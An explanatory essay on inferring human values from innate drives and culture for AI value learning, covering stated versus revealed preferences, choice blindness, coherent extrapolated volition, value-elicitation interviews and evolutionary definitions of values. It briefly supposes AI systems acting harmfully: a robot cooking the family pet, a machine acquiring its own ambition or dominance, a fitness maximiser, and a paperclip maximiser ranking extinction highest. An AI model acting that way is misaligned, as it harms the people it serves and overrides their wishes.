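# Inferring human values from innate drives and culture: the case for and against

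## What does it mean to infer values from drives and culture?

Inferring human values from innate drives and culture means working out what people value by studying the motives they develop without being taught and the societies they have built, giving less weight to what they say they value. The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Most explicit proposals, though, come from artificial intelligence researchers, who want AI systems to act in line with "human values" but have no agreed definition of the phrase.

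Writing human values down as a list of instructions would leave gaps, because people don't think to state every rule. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that has correctly worked out that the family pet is nutritious but has no information about the family's attachment to it, and so serves it for dinner. A more capable machine could do more damage through the same kind of gap. Asking people what they value is also unreliable, because they misjudge their own motives and have never considered most of the situations in which a machine might act. These problems motivate value learning, in which an AI system starts out unsure what people value and infers it from evidence.

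### The basic terms

A preference ranks one option above another. Someone who orders tea in a café that also serves coffee prefers tea, at least that morning. If she tells the waiter she prefers tea, she has given a stated preference. If a man at the next table infers this from her cup, he has attributed a revealed preference to her.

Values are harder to define. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. In one sense, which Gabriel takes from social psychology, values are ideals that members of a culture share about what is good or bad. A man might prefer to steal something, and the theft might serve his interests, even though it goes against his values. Writers on value learning tend to use the word more loosely, for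 anything a person cares about.

Philosophers divide values in this loose sense into instrumental and terminal ones. A commuter's bus pass has instrumental value to her because it gets her home, and she would throw it away if the buses became free. Her children's company has terminal value because she wants it for its own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's list of terminal values has more than 25 entries, including life, health and happiness. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes even that list as incomplete.

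An innate drive is a motive that people develop without being taught it. A baby who cries when her mother leaves the room is showing one. Culture is the customs, beliefs, skills and rules that people learn from one another and pass on. Taking one's shoes off at a friend's door, for example, is automatic in some countries and unknown in others. A culture-dependent value is one that a person would not hold, or would hold differently, if they had grown up in another culture. In a caricatured but useful example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligent machine to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Modern Greeks would not, though their innate drives have presumably changed little since then.

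Extrapolation means working out what someone would want under conditions other than their present ones. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think she would have asked for it had she known. People rarely notice doing this, but it depends on a model of the friend, and more so as the imagined conditions move further from the real ones. Guessing what she would drink is much easier than predicting what she would think of marriage or property after two hundred years of reflection.

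### The general recipe

The proposals differ in detail, but they share a recipe with three steps.

1. Identify the drives that people have in common.
2. Sample the cultures in which people have expressed those drives.
3. Infer from both what people value, or what they would value in conditions that have not yet arisen.

Sarma and Hay come closest to describing the whole process of inferring values from drives and culture. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. They base the drives on affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion, and on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems that all mammals share, including fear, care and play. For culture, they propose a thought experiment in which an AI system studies the digitised body of human literature and cinema, along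 with what people are currently reporting over the Internet. The system starts with the mammalian drives as a rough guess about what motivates people, then forms hypotheses, checks them against this material, and revises the guess until it reflects the finer detail of human society.

The drives are meant to narrow the range of values a learner has to consider. Inverse reinforcement learning, a common technique for inferring values, uses a record of an agent's actions to look for the reward the agent was pursuing. A learner that begins with no assumptions must consider a vast number of possible rewards. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), a follow-up to Sarma and Hay's article, argues that a learner with a more accurate starting point may need fewer examples. For a system that acts in the world while it learns, fewer examples should also mean fewer harmful mistakes.

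Researchers agree less about what culture adds. Sarma and Hay hold that cultures supply a real part of human values, and *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) likewise lists the products of deliberation and cultural inheritance as a separate component. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a more recent essay, gives culture a smaller part. It defines human values as evolved adaptations concerning which outcomes humans prefer. These adaptations rank some outcomes firmly (the death of all humans ranks very low) but leave many others unranked, and societies rank the rest in different ways to suit their circumstances. On this view, we could never learn from drives alone how much individual freedom to trade for social cohesion, because evolution left that open.

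Both versions need a way to see past surface differences. Sarma and Hay borrow an example from negotiation theory, in which two friends are choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food because it is spicy, and the other wants Italian food for the noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits them both. The cuisines were only positions, and the underlying values were compatible. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures might have the same structure.

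Some surely do, but the example is a favorable one because spice and noodles happen to go together. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become the next chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a puzzle about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Someone inferring values from drives and culture might trace both ambitions to a shared drive for standing or for exploration, and might be right. But finding a shared drive would not resolve the conflict between two hunter-gatherers who both want to be chief.

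### Two meanings of "preserved"

Some discussions call the drives at the base of the inference "preserved", which can mean two things. It can mean that evolution has preserved a drive, so that related species have all kept it from a common ancestor. Panksepp and Biven claim this about their emotional systems, which they locate in subcortical brain regions that humans share with other mammals. It can also mean that a designer requires the learner to treat a drive as fixed, whatever else the learner discovers. The first is an empirical claim that evidence could overturn, while the second is a design choice that no experiment could show to be true or false.

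A drive can be ancient and universal without being held fixed in the system, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. Sarma and Hay treat ancient drives as a first guess that the system goes on to refine, although their article allows that one could imagine an extreme version with predetermined values and no learning. The liking for sugar and fat shows why holding an ancient drive fixed needs a separate argument. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* uses it as an example of a drive that suited hunter-gatherers and now gives people diabetes and heart attacks. Many people who have the drive would be glad to have less of it, and a designer who fixed it in place would be overruling them.

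### Coherent extrapolated volition

Much of this work responds to, or at least has to address, an older proposal. In May 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), suggested that a superintelligent AI should begin from what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more would correct mistakes of fact, as when a man asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond. Being more the people we wished we were covers a man who wants to kill an enemy out of hatred but would like to be rid of the hatred. Yudkowsky included growing up together because people form their views in company, and a version of someone who had reasoned alone would be a poor guide. The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and whether they would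 agree on much is an open question. CEV starts from living people, whose innate and cultural parts are mixed together, and doesn't need to separate the two. Yudkowsky also thought that human psychology contained hundreds of drives and that any short list of principles would leave most of them out. He was criticizing people who wanted to program an AI with a few moral rules, but the same concern applies to anyone who starts from seven emotional systems.

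Yudkowsky went on defending CEV as an ideal, although the 2004 text contains a note that it went out of date within two days, and *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* repeats the claim that he thought CEV obsolete almost at once. The same note adds that the text "isn't too far from the mark", and he mainly corrected a confusion between a procedure for finding out what humanity wants and a description of a pleasant society to live in. He gave up, or perhaps never held, the idea that anyone should try CEV first. Arbital presents it as the right target only for people who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with something so complicated. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he calls it "unworkable" as a first attempt, because human values are too complex to teach a machine on the first try. A 2023 note on the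 Arbital page, signed with his initials, goes further and expresses doubt that humans of ordinary intelligence should try to implement it even after long deliberation. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still names CEV as a proposal but argues that disputes over its details should not come first today.

### The host and the stranger

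Suppose a hungry stranger knocks at a door and the man who lives there gives him the last meal in the house. An observer sees the act, but it could have at least four motives. The host may feel an innate sympathy for someone in distress. He may care about his reputation in the village. He may have grown up with the rule that a host must feed a guest, and follow it for its own sake. Or he may hope the stranger will return the favor one day.

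Any of these motives would explain the gift, so we cannot tell from the gift alone which one moved him. In other circumstances, the motives would lead him to act in different ways. The table treats each motive as if it acted alone, though in a real host it probably would not.

| The host's motive | Nobody else will ever hear of it | The stranger can never repay him | The stranger has already eaten |
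|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Gives the meal | Gives the meal | Keeps it |
| Reputation | Keeps it | Gives the meal, if the neighbours will hear | Offers it, if the neighbours expect it |
| Rule of hospitality | Gives the meal | Gives the meal | Offers it anyway |
| Hope of a return | Gives the meal, if the stranger will remember | Keeps it | Offers it, if the gesture might earn a favour |

Sympathy and the rule of hospitality are terminal values for the host, while the good name and the future favour matter because of what they bring him (though some people want a good name for its own sake, which would make it a terminal value for them). Whether a motive is terminal is a separate question from whether it is innate or cultural. The man who follows the rule of hospitality learned it, and he might have shut the door if he had grown up among people without such a rule. But he can hold it as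 firmly, and as much for its own sake, as another man feels pity. An observer who assumed that terminal values must be innate, and that culture adds only means to them, would misread him.

Anyone who has to act for the host in a situation he has never faced needs to know which of these men he is. Sarma and Hay point out that behaviour a family needs in a war zone may lose its purpose once the family reaches safety, and that an AI system that solved major problems in food production might likewise make old behaviour unnecessary. If strangers no longer arrived hungry, a host who gave out of sympathy would have what he wanted, whoever fed them. A host who valued hospitality for its own sake would have lost something, because nobody would need his table any more. A planner who had recorded the gift as a way of getting food to the hungry would wrongly count both hosts as satisfied.

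## Why not simply ask people what they value?

Asking the host why he gave away his meal would be the quickest way to find out, but he might say that he felt sorry for the stranger when he was really thinking of his reputation, and he might even believe it. Critics of stated preferences give four main reasons to distrust such answers: people hide what they want, they learn to want only what they can get, they often don't know their own reasons, and they have no view yet about situations they have never faced. All but the third are also problems for an observer who only watches people.

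### Hiding what one wants

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" in a 1987 article and developed the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A person falsifies his preference when he chooses to convey a public preference that differs from his private one, which is "what he would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*). Suppose a villager thinks the annual feast costs too much but votes for it because everyone else seems to want it. If most of his neighbours do the same, the village will keep paying for a feast that most villagers would rather drop.

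Kuran's evidence is largely historical. The political philosopher Loren Lomasky highlights Kuran's analyses of the sudden collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe, the survival of the Indian caste system over centuries, and the scarcity of open opposition to affirmative action in the United States. Kuran argues that the Communist regimes collapsed suddenly because many citizens disliked their governments but kept quiet until they saw others protest. This is plausible, but the same account can explain a regime's survival about as well as its fall, so history alone is a weak test of it.

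Defenders of asking reply that a researcher can often remove the pressure. Anonymous surveys help, and *Preference falsification*, an encyclopedia article on Kuran's idea, also mentions list experiments. In a list experiment, half the respondents might see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody had to admit it. The method can estimate how common a view is in a group, but it can't identify which individuals hold it. The researcher also has to suspect in advance what people are hiding.

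Watching people instead of asking them wouldn't remove the problem. The villager who voted for the feast also attends it and claps, so someone who studied his conduct, or his village's songs and stories about the feast, would still be studying the same public preference. Asking him privately might work better than either.

### Wanting only what one can get

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He believes this, so he would give the same answer in an anonymous survey. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their desires to what is available. In Elster's account, this happens without the person noticing, and he distinguished it from deliberate efforts to want less, such as a Stoic's.

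The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may limit their desires to what seems feasible, and then report little dissatisfaction. One of his examples is a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported better health because they had learned to expect less, not because they were so much healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes badly nourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as changeable.

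But an outsider can use this argument to justify ignoring almost anyone. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, has warned that people may dismiss a disabled person's contentment as adaptation simply because they can't imagine sharing it. Serene Khader, who has written on adaptive preferences, points out that a woman who goes along with an unfair custom may know it is unfair and be making the best of bad options. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to talk to the people concerned. In Nussbaum's example, much of the evidence that the women's earlier acceptance was adaptive comes from what they said once they knew things could be different. That supports asking people again under better conditions, which is a modest kind of extrapolation.

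When people have stopped hoping for something, their choices are no more reliable than their answers as evidence of whether they value it, because a girl who has given up on school doesn't apply to one. Innate drives look more promising, since a woman still gets thirsty after she stops complaining about the well. But it is much harder to see which drive an observer could use to infer that she would want schooling or a vote.

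### Not knowing one's own reasons

A person can be honest and well provided for and still be wrong about why they made a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

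Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26 percent. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had more time to decide, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Most people explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

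People can fail to notice when their moral opinions have been reversed, even though such opinions might seem more stable than a preference for one face over another. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a park a survey on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements on current issues, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. The experimenter then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper with the original wording had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing two statements with the opposite meaning beside the unchanged ratings. Participants corrected 47 percent of these reversals, either immediately or in the interview afterwards, but 69 percent of participants left at least one uncorrected. Many argued fluently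 for the side they had just opposed.

People noticed more often when they had given a stronger rating, but those who had marked the very end of the scale still missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who believed they had strong moral convictions in general were no more likely to notice. Asking about a preference can also change it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have found choice blindness in a variety of domains, and that people can come to like the swapped option more within seconds of accepting it.

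The experiments don't show that people simply invent their reasons. Someone who cares about both privacy and terrorism can speak sincerely on either side of the e-mail question, even though he has lost track of the number he circled. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports more recent studies that tested self-knowledge directly.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several attributes, much as someone picking a flat weighs rent against commuting time, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Across the studies, the average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants also identified the exact method they had used to decide, two to three times as many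 as guessing would produce. These were controlled tasks with the attributes laid out in advance, unlike most people's choice of a religion. Still, the results suggest that people's accounts of their reasons are usually some evidence of what those reasons were, even when the accounts need checking.

### Situations nobody has faced

A list of people's preferences doesn't show how those preferences would change in new circumstances. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, illustrates this with American law, which once held that a landowner controlled the space above his land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". People had little reason to object until the aeroplane arrived and any flight across the country could involve a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. If a surveyor had asked landowners in 1850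 how far up their property went, they might have said "indefinitely", and enforcing that answer a century later would have stopped aircraft from flying over their land.

Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed acceptable because it took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. Judging that requires knowing why people wanted to control the space above their land. If they wanted light, quiet and nobody building over their roofs, a plane at a great height does them little harm. His criticism applies to any approach that treats preferences as black boxes, including those that use records of choices instead of survey answers. Such records from 1850 would not have covered aeroplanes, because no landowner had ever chosen whether to let one pass.

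Asking people again when a new situation arises, as Congress and the courts in effect did, works if there is time and the people answering understand what is new. It works less well for a machine that has to act before anyone has considered the question. In that case, it would help to have already asked people for the reasons behind their judgments as well as the judgments themselves.

### Asking in a better way

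People tend to answer a direct question about their values with a goal, a rule or a slogan. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think a better interview can elicit values instead. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them beyond their usefulness for the choice at hand. Someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

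In their method, a chatbot interviews participants. Each participant chooses a difficult question that somebody might put to an AI system, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a pregnancy, and says what the system should consider in its reply. If a participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It keeps asking what the person paid attention to. The result is a "values card", a short list of those things with a title and a summary. In the trial, 97 percent of participants arrived at a card, including some who had started from "Abortion is murder".

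The cards often conflict less than the slogans do. One participant might write that an adviser should help the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Another might write that the adviser should help her find older people in her life whose experience could give her perspective. A pro-choice voter and a religious conservative could have written these cards, and an adviser could follow both.

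The researchers then have to decide which card should guide a reply. They use a language model to write short stories in which a fictional person stops choosing by one value and starts choosing by another. Participants say whether the person has become wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else important. Where a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation only. These arrows form the "moral graph". The researchers rank its values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. If one person judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, the first person's judgement also adds to D's score.

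Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. This produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle (a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the last). Of the participants, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers then looked at 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the method can find relevant experience without anyone appointing experts, though it comes from a single value in a single scenario.

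This answers some of the earlier objections well. Participants have no neighbours listening in, and having to describe past choices makes it harder to recite a party line. The cards also seem to carry over to other situations. When participants chose the values they considered wise for their own scenario, they selected cards written for a different scenario about as often as cards written for theirs (38.3 percent against 38.2). This partly addresses the landowner's problem, but all three scenarios concerned a chatbot answering a question, so they differ less from one another than farmland does from aviation.

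It is less clear that the method avoids the problem of choice blindness. People who feel well represented by a card may be right, but many of Hall's participants also stood by answers they had never given. The stories raise a similar worry, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A harder test would slip in some cards that contradict what the participant said, or reverse some stories, and count how many people objected. The method also doesn't help much where everyone has adapted to the same deprivation, because a graph can't contain a wiser value that no participant holds. All the participants were American, so nobody yet knows how well it would work across very different cultures.

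### The same answer from different values

A recent study shows why the reasons behind an answer are worth collecting. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build Re3Culture, a dataset that includes responses to over 6,000 questions about concrete situations. For each question, participants ranked the values they thought relevant, then wrote an answer guided by that ranking.

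The researchers reduced each answer to its conclusion and searched for pairs of people who reached nearly the same conclusion but held different values. In one pair, both participants wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore gave accuracy as the reason, while the one from China put public safety and social order first. In another, two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours shouldn't press anyone to set the air conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. One cared most about respecting people's freedom to choose, and the other about educating people with facts and using resources responsibly. These pairs show that people with different values can give nearly the same answer, but Yao and colleagues offer them as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are.

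Even a rare mismatch could matter once circumstances change. Suppose a news report is true but likely to start a panic. Someone who objects to misinformation because it is inaccurate has no reason to suppress the report, while someone who objects because it threatens public order might want it held back. A learner that stored only their shared answer would treat them alike. The example of the host and his meal showed this problem with learning from actions, and the two participants show that learning from what people say has the same problem unless they include their reasons.

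Choices can reveal even less about values than bottom-line answers do. Yao and colleagues also examined 775 conversations in which people had compared replies from AI systems on moral or controversial topics and explained their preferences. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent mentioned factual content. People didn't become steadily more likely to cite values as the difference in values between the two replies grew. Anyone who tried to infer values from these preferences would mostly learn which replies people found useful. Choices between chatbot replies are an unusual kind of choice, but formal results also limit what even a complete record of behaviour could establish about a person's values.

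In the study, each participant filled in a standard questionnaire on ten broad values, and the researchers checked whether it predicted how that person ranked values in particular situations. Its predictions of the order were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants' priorities varied by topic. On average, they put conformity above self-direction for questions about law and social justice, but self-direction well above conformity for questions about their own lives. Asking someone whether he values freedom or order therefore reveals little about what he would want in a given case.

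Rankings tied to a situation did better, although the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Participants wrote their answers with their rankings in front of them, so the answers were likely to fit the values they had ranked, and an AI judge found that 95.3 percent did. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, 84.5 percent of the answers still fitted, so even a full written answer often doesn't show which of the two the person ranked first.

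Re3Culture is also relevant to preference falsification. It asked participants to answer once for themselves and once as they thought their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When language models played members of these cultures, their answers were nearly always closer to the expected answers than to the personal ones. One explanation is that the models' training texts record public preferences better than private ones. If so, an AI system that studied a culture's books and films would learn much of what people think they are supposed to value, but would still need to ask them whether they actually value it.

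### What asking can supply

Observing people can suggest why they did something, but asking them lets them give a reason and then defend it, qualify it or take it back. If a host says that no guest should leave his house hungry, we can ask what he would do for a guest who had already eaten. He may realize that he had never thought about it. This is a problem for anyone trying to measure values as a fixed quantity, but people ordinarily work out what their values commit them to by considering such questions.

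Asking people also shows which of their motives they endorse. Sotala borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. His purchases reveal the craving. If the addict checked into a clinic, an observer might guess that he wants to be rid of it, but he can simply say so. A learner has to know which desire he endorses before it can consider whether his endorsement gives that desire authority over the other.

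Even an accurate prediction of what someone values cannot replace their consent. A surgeon may be able to predict, almost without error, that a patient will agree to an operation, but she still has to ask because the patient is entitled to decide. A system that has inferred someone's values from their drives and culture must likewise ask before acting on them. Klingefjord and colleagues' approach requires that the people affected recognise and endorse the values a model follows, and they admit that their trial met this condition only in part. Participants approved of the graph, but they had not yet seen how a model trained on it would behave.

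## How would the inference start from innate drives?

Inferring adult values from innate drives requires an account of how people get from one to the other. A newborn cries when she is hungry or alone, but she has no opinion about hospitality, privacy or property. Sarma and Hay treat the drives as a first guess for a learner to correct. Sotala describes a process in the brain that could turn rewards into values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed running a similar process inside a machine, and a more recent essay makes evolution part of the definition of "human values".

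### Seven emotions as a first guess

Sarma and Hay take their first data from animals. Panksepp and Biven's seven emotional systems are seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Researchers can study each one in behaviour and look for the brain regions behind it. Seeking drives exploration and supports the other systems, as when a mother looks for food for her young. A young animal feels panic or grief when it loses its caregiver. In play, animals often take turns at being dominant and submissive, which helps distinguish play from fighting.

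Suppose the learner then sees a mother give her dinner to her child. She may want the child to eat, dislike the dish, or want an empty plate. A learner with no assumptions has no reason to favour any of these explanations. One that starts from the seven systems expects mothers to care for their young, so it might initially give care a probability of 90 percent and the other two 5 percent each. If all three explanations predict the gift equally well, seeing it won't change these probabilities, so the learner has to rely on them until it sees her in other circumstances.

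That makes the quality of the first guess important. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they pass over the controversies and rival theories in the neuroscience they rely on, and a learner that starts out confident in a false theory will need more evidence to abandon it. They suggest that researchers could one day check the theory by inferring goals from large collections of videos of people, other mammals and animals that aren't mammals, then comparing the results. If the seven systems underlie human motives, the goals inferred for people should be more like those of other mammals than those of non-mammals such as lizards.

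The learner can revise all of its starting assumptions, and it ends up with a more detailed model of what people value. Much of that detail comes from history, but a child can learn her culture's rituals around food without living through the history behind them. Sarma and Hay think an AI system might do the same.

But a machine could infer very little about human values from the seven systems alone, even setting aside whether it should serve rage. The household robot that cooked the family pet would have done better if it had expected people to form attachments to animals. The same family may eat pork, though, and Sarma and Hay admit that the line between animals people love and animals they eat is far from obvious. On a farm, one animal can be both. The robot would have to learn how to treat each animal from the family and the culture around it.

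### How a reward could become a value

Sotala offers an account of what happens between the drive and the value. He borrows it from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards and penalties. A reward is something the agent receives now, such as the taste of food. The value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from there on, given how it tends to act. The standard formula is:

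V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive moments, and E means the average over what might happen. γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and a meal worth 10 arrives at the third moment, the kitchen has a value of 8.1 before anyone has eaten.

Innate drives determine what counts as a reward. No animal can observe its own lifetime reproductive success, so natural selection has favoured animals that are rewarded by whatever tended to accompany success in the past. Sotala cites a simulation by Satinder Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing to improve their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function for these agents rewarded practising simple skills early, because they could combine those skills into something useful later. This could explain why children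 enjoy play that brings them no other reward.

Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that these concepts come to carry good or bad feelings of their own. For example, a boy who eats well in his grandmother's kitchen might grow to love it. The kitchen has only instrumental value to him if he would lose interest as soon as the meals stopped, but it has acquired terminal value if he still loves it as an old man, long after anyone last cooked there. On this account, people can learn terminal values, as the host who grew up with a rule of hospitality did.

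Feelings behave in some ways as a value function should. Rats normally dislike intense salt, but a rat short of salt starts to want it even before tasting it again. Bad feelings also spread from their cause to whatever leads up to it. Someone who fears snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, and later grow anxious about any situation where a friend might suggest one.

Culture could work through the same process. Some temples in Orissa, India, have zones of increasing purity: foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Sotala follows here, suggests that children who grow up with such rules later find the idea of sacredness self-evident.

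A learner that used this theory would first find out what a particular person finds rewarding. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For a situation the person had never faced, it would estimate how rewarding life would be in that situation and predict how much the person would come to value it. In this theory, the process that turns rewards into values is the same for everyone, but the rewards and concepts can differ from person to person. Sotala contrasts this with Eren Sezener's 2015 proposal to search all possible programs for one that generates the person's rewards, favouring simple programs. Sotala doubts that simplicity alone would lead the search to psychologically plausible values.

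He concedes that his theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. He also has to choose between wanting and liking. These depend on distinct brain processes, so a person can crave something without enjoying it. He builds mainly on liking because it seems closer to what matters to people, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

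The conjecture seems doubtful in the case of someone who sits with a dying friend. She values being there, though she may like nothing about it. Sotala could answer that she has warm feelings about being loyal, and he may be right. But if he can always find a pleasant concept behind a choice, no choice could count against the theory. Predicting how people would come to feel is also risky. A learner that relied on the later feelings of people like the widows of Singur might infer that deprivation suited them.

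### Raising a machine like a child

A designer could skip the map and have the machine acquire values for itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this "associative value accretion". According to *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes on the book, the AI would start with some machinery for forming appropriate new values and would form them as it interacted with its environment, as people appear to. For example, a girl comes to love her best friend because she was born able to become attached to the people she grows up with.

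The designer fixes the starting drives and the rules for forming new values, and the machine's own experience supplies the data. The result is an agent with its own values rather than a description of someone else's. In another of Bostrom's options, motivational scaffolding, designers give the machine temporary values and replace them once its concepts are good enough to express the intended ones. Children develop differently, because they keep innate drives such as hunger even after they grow up and come to care about things like justice.

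A machine that faithfully copied human development might come to want things for itself, just as even a well-raised child wants her own dinner and her friends' good opinion. A critic commenting on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes a similar point about copying human values in general, which include ambition and a desire for dominance. These would be more dangerous in a powerful machine than in a child. Designers could leave out the troublesome drives, but the machine would then differ from any human child, and they couldn't assume that a good upbringing would have its usual effect. They would also have to decide which upbringing to give it.

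The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks the book exaggerates the problem. He sees no good reason to believe that giving a computer an ethical point of view is much harder than making it intelligent. Language models have since provided support for part of his view. In *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a post from May 2026, the independent alignment researcher Roger Dearnaley argues that a model trained on tens of trillions of words and word fragments already understands human morality well, in many cultural versions. Designers don't need to develop that knowledge from innate drives. They still need to make the machine care about what it knows, which Dearnaley considers the hard part, and to specify which part of that knowledge they mean by "human values".

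### Values as products of evolution

Dearnaley had already proposed a definition in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 23 December 2025. He defines human values as evolved adaptations about outcomes, so the data would come from evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour and emotion as results of natural selection, and from related sciences. The definition stays fixed while the science improves. At first, the learner would get only a description of what to look for and a few firm rankings. The full account of human values would come at the end of a long research project.

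He asks only what moral intuitions people have and why they have them. He sets aside whether moral truths exist, and he doesn't claim that evolved values are morally correct. He also distinguishes values from reproductive success. *Constitutional AI Alignment* points out that a machine built to maximise people's evolutionary fitness might turn them into bacteria, because the same resources could support many more bacteria than humans. Natural selection explains how people came to have their desires, and the machine should pursue those desires.

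Some of these adaptations concern what a person wants for himself and his family, while others help people live together. In Dearnaley's example, a man may want all the money in every bank vault in town, but he also belongs to a species with a sense of fairness. He knows that most of the money isn't his and that society will punish him if he takes it. Dearnaley uses fairness to settle whose values count, by treating members of a social group as roughly equal. In a world of global trade, he takes that group to include everyone.

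### Why the ranking has gaps

Dearnaley thinks that evolved moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes. Unlike a complete ordering, a partial ordering leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, meaning that neither is better and they aren't tied. If two jobs are exactly tied, a small pay rise in one should make it the better job. But if they are unranked because one offers more freedom and the other better company, a small pay rise may not settle which is better.

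A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, so it ranks all of them. It fits a partial ordering if it gives A a higher number than B whenever the ordering puts A above B. It can rank the remaining pairs either way.

This example has four possible futures. The first is a free society, where people are prosperous and individual rights usually take priority over the group's wishes. The second is a close-knit society that is just as prosperous, but where the group's wishes usually take priority. In the third, most people survive a long famine, and in the fourth, everyone dies. The example assumes that evolved preferences rank both prosperous societies above the famine and the famine above extinction, but don't rank the two prosperous societies against each other. The numbers below are invented.

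| Future | Function A | Function B | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free society | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Close-knit society | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Famine | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 10 |

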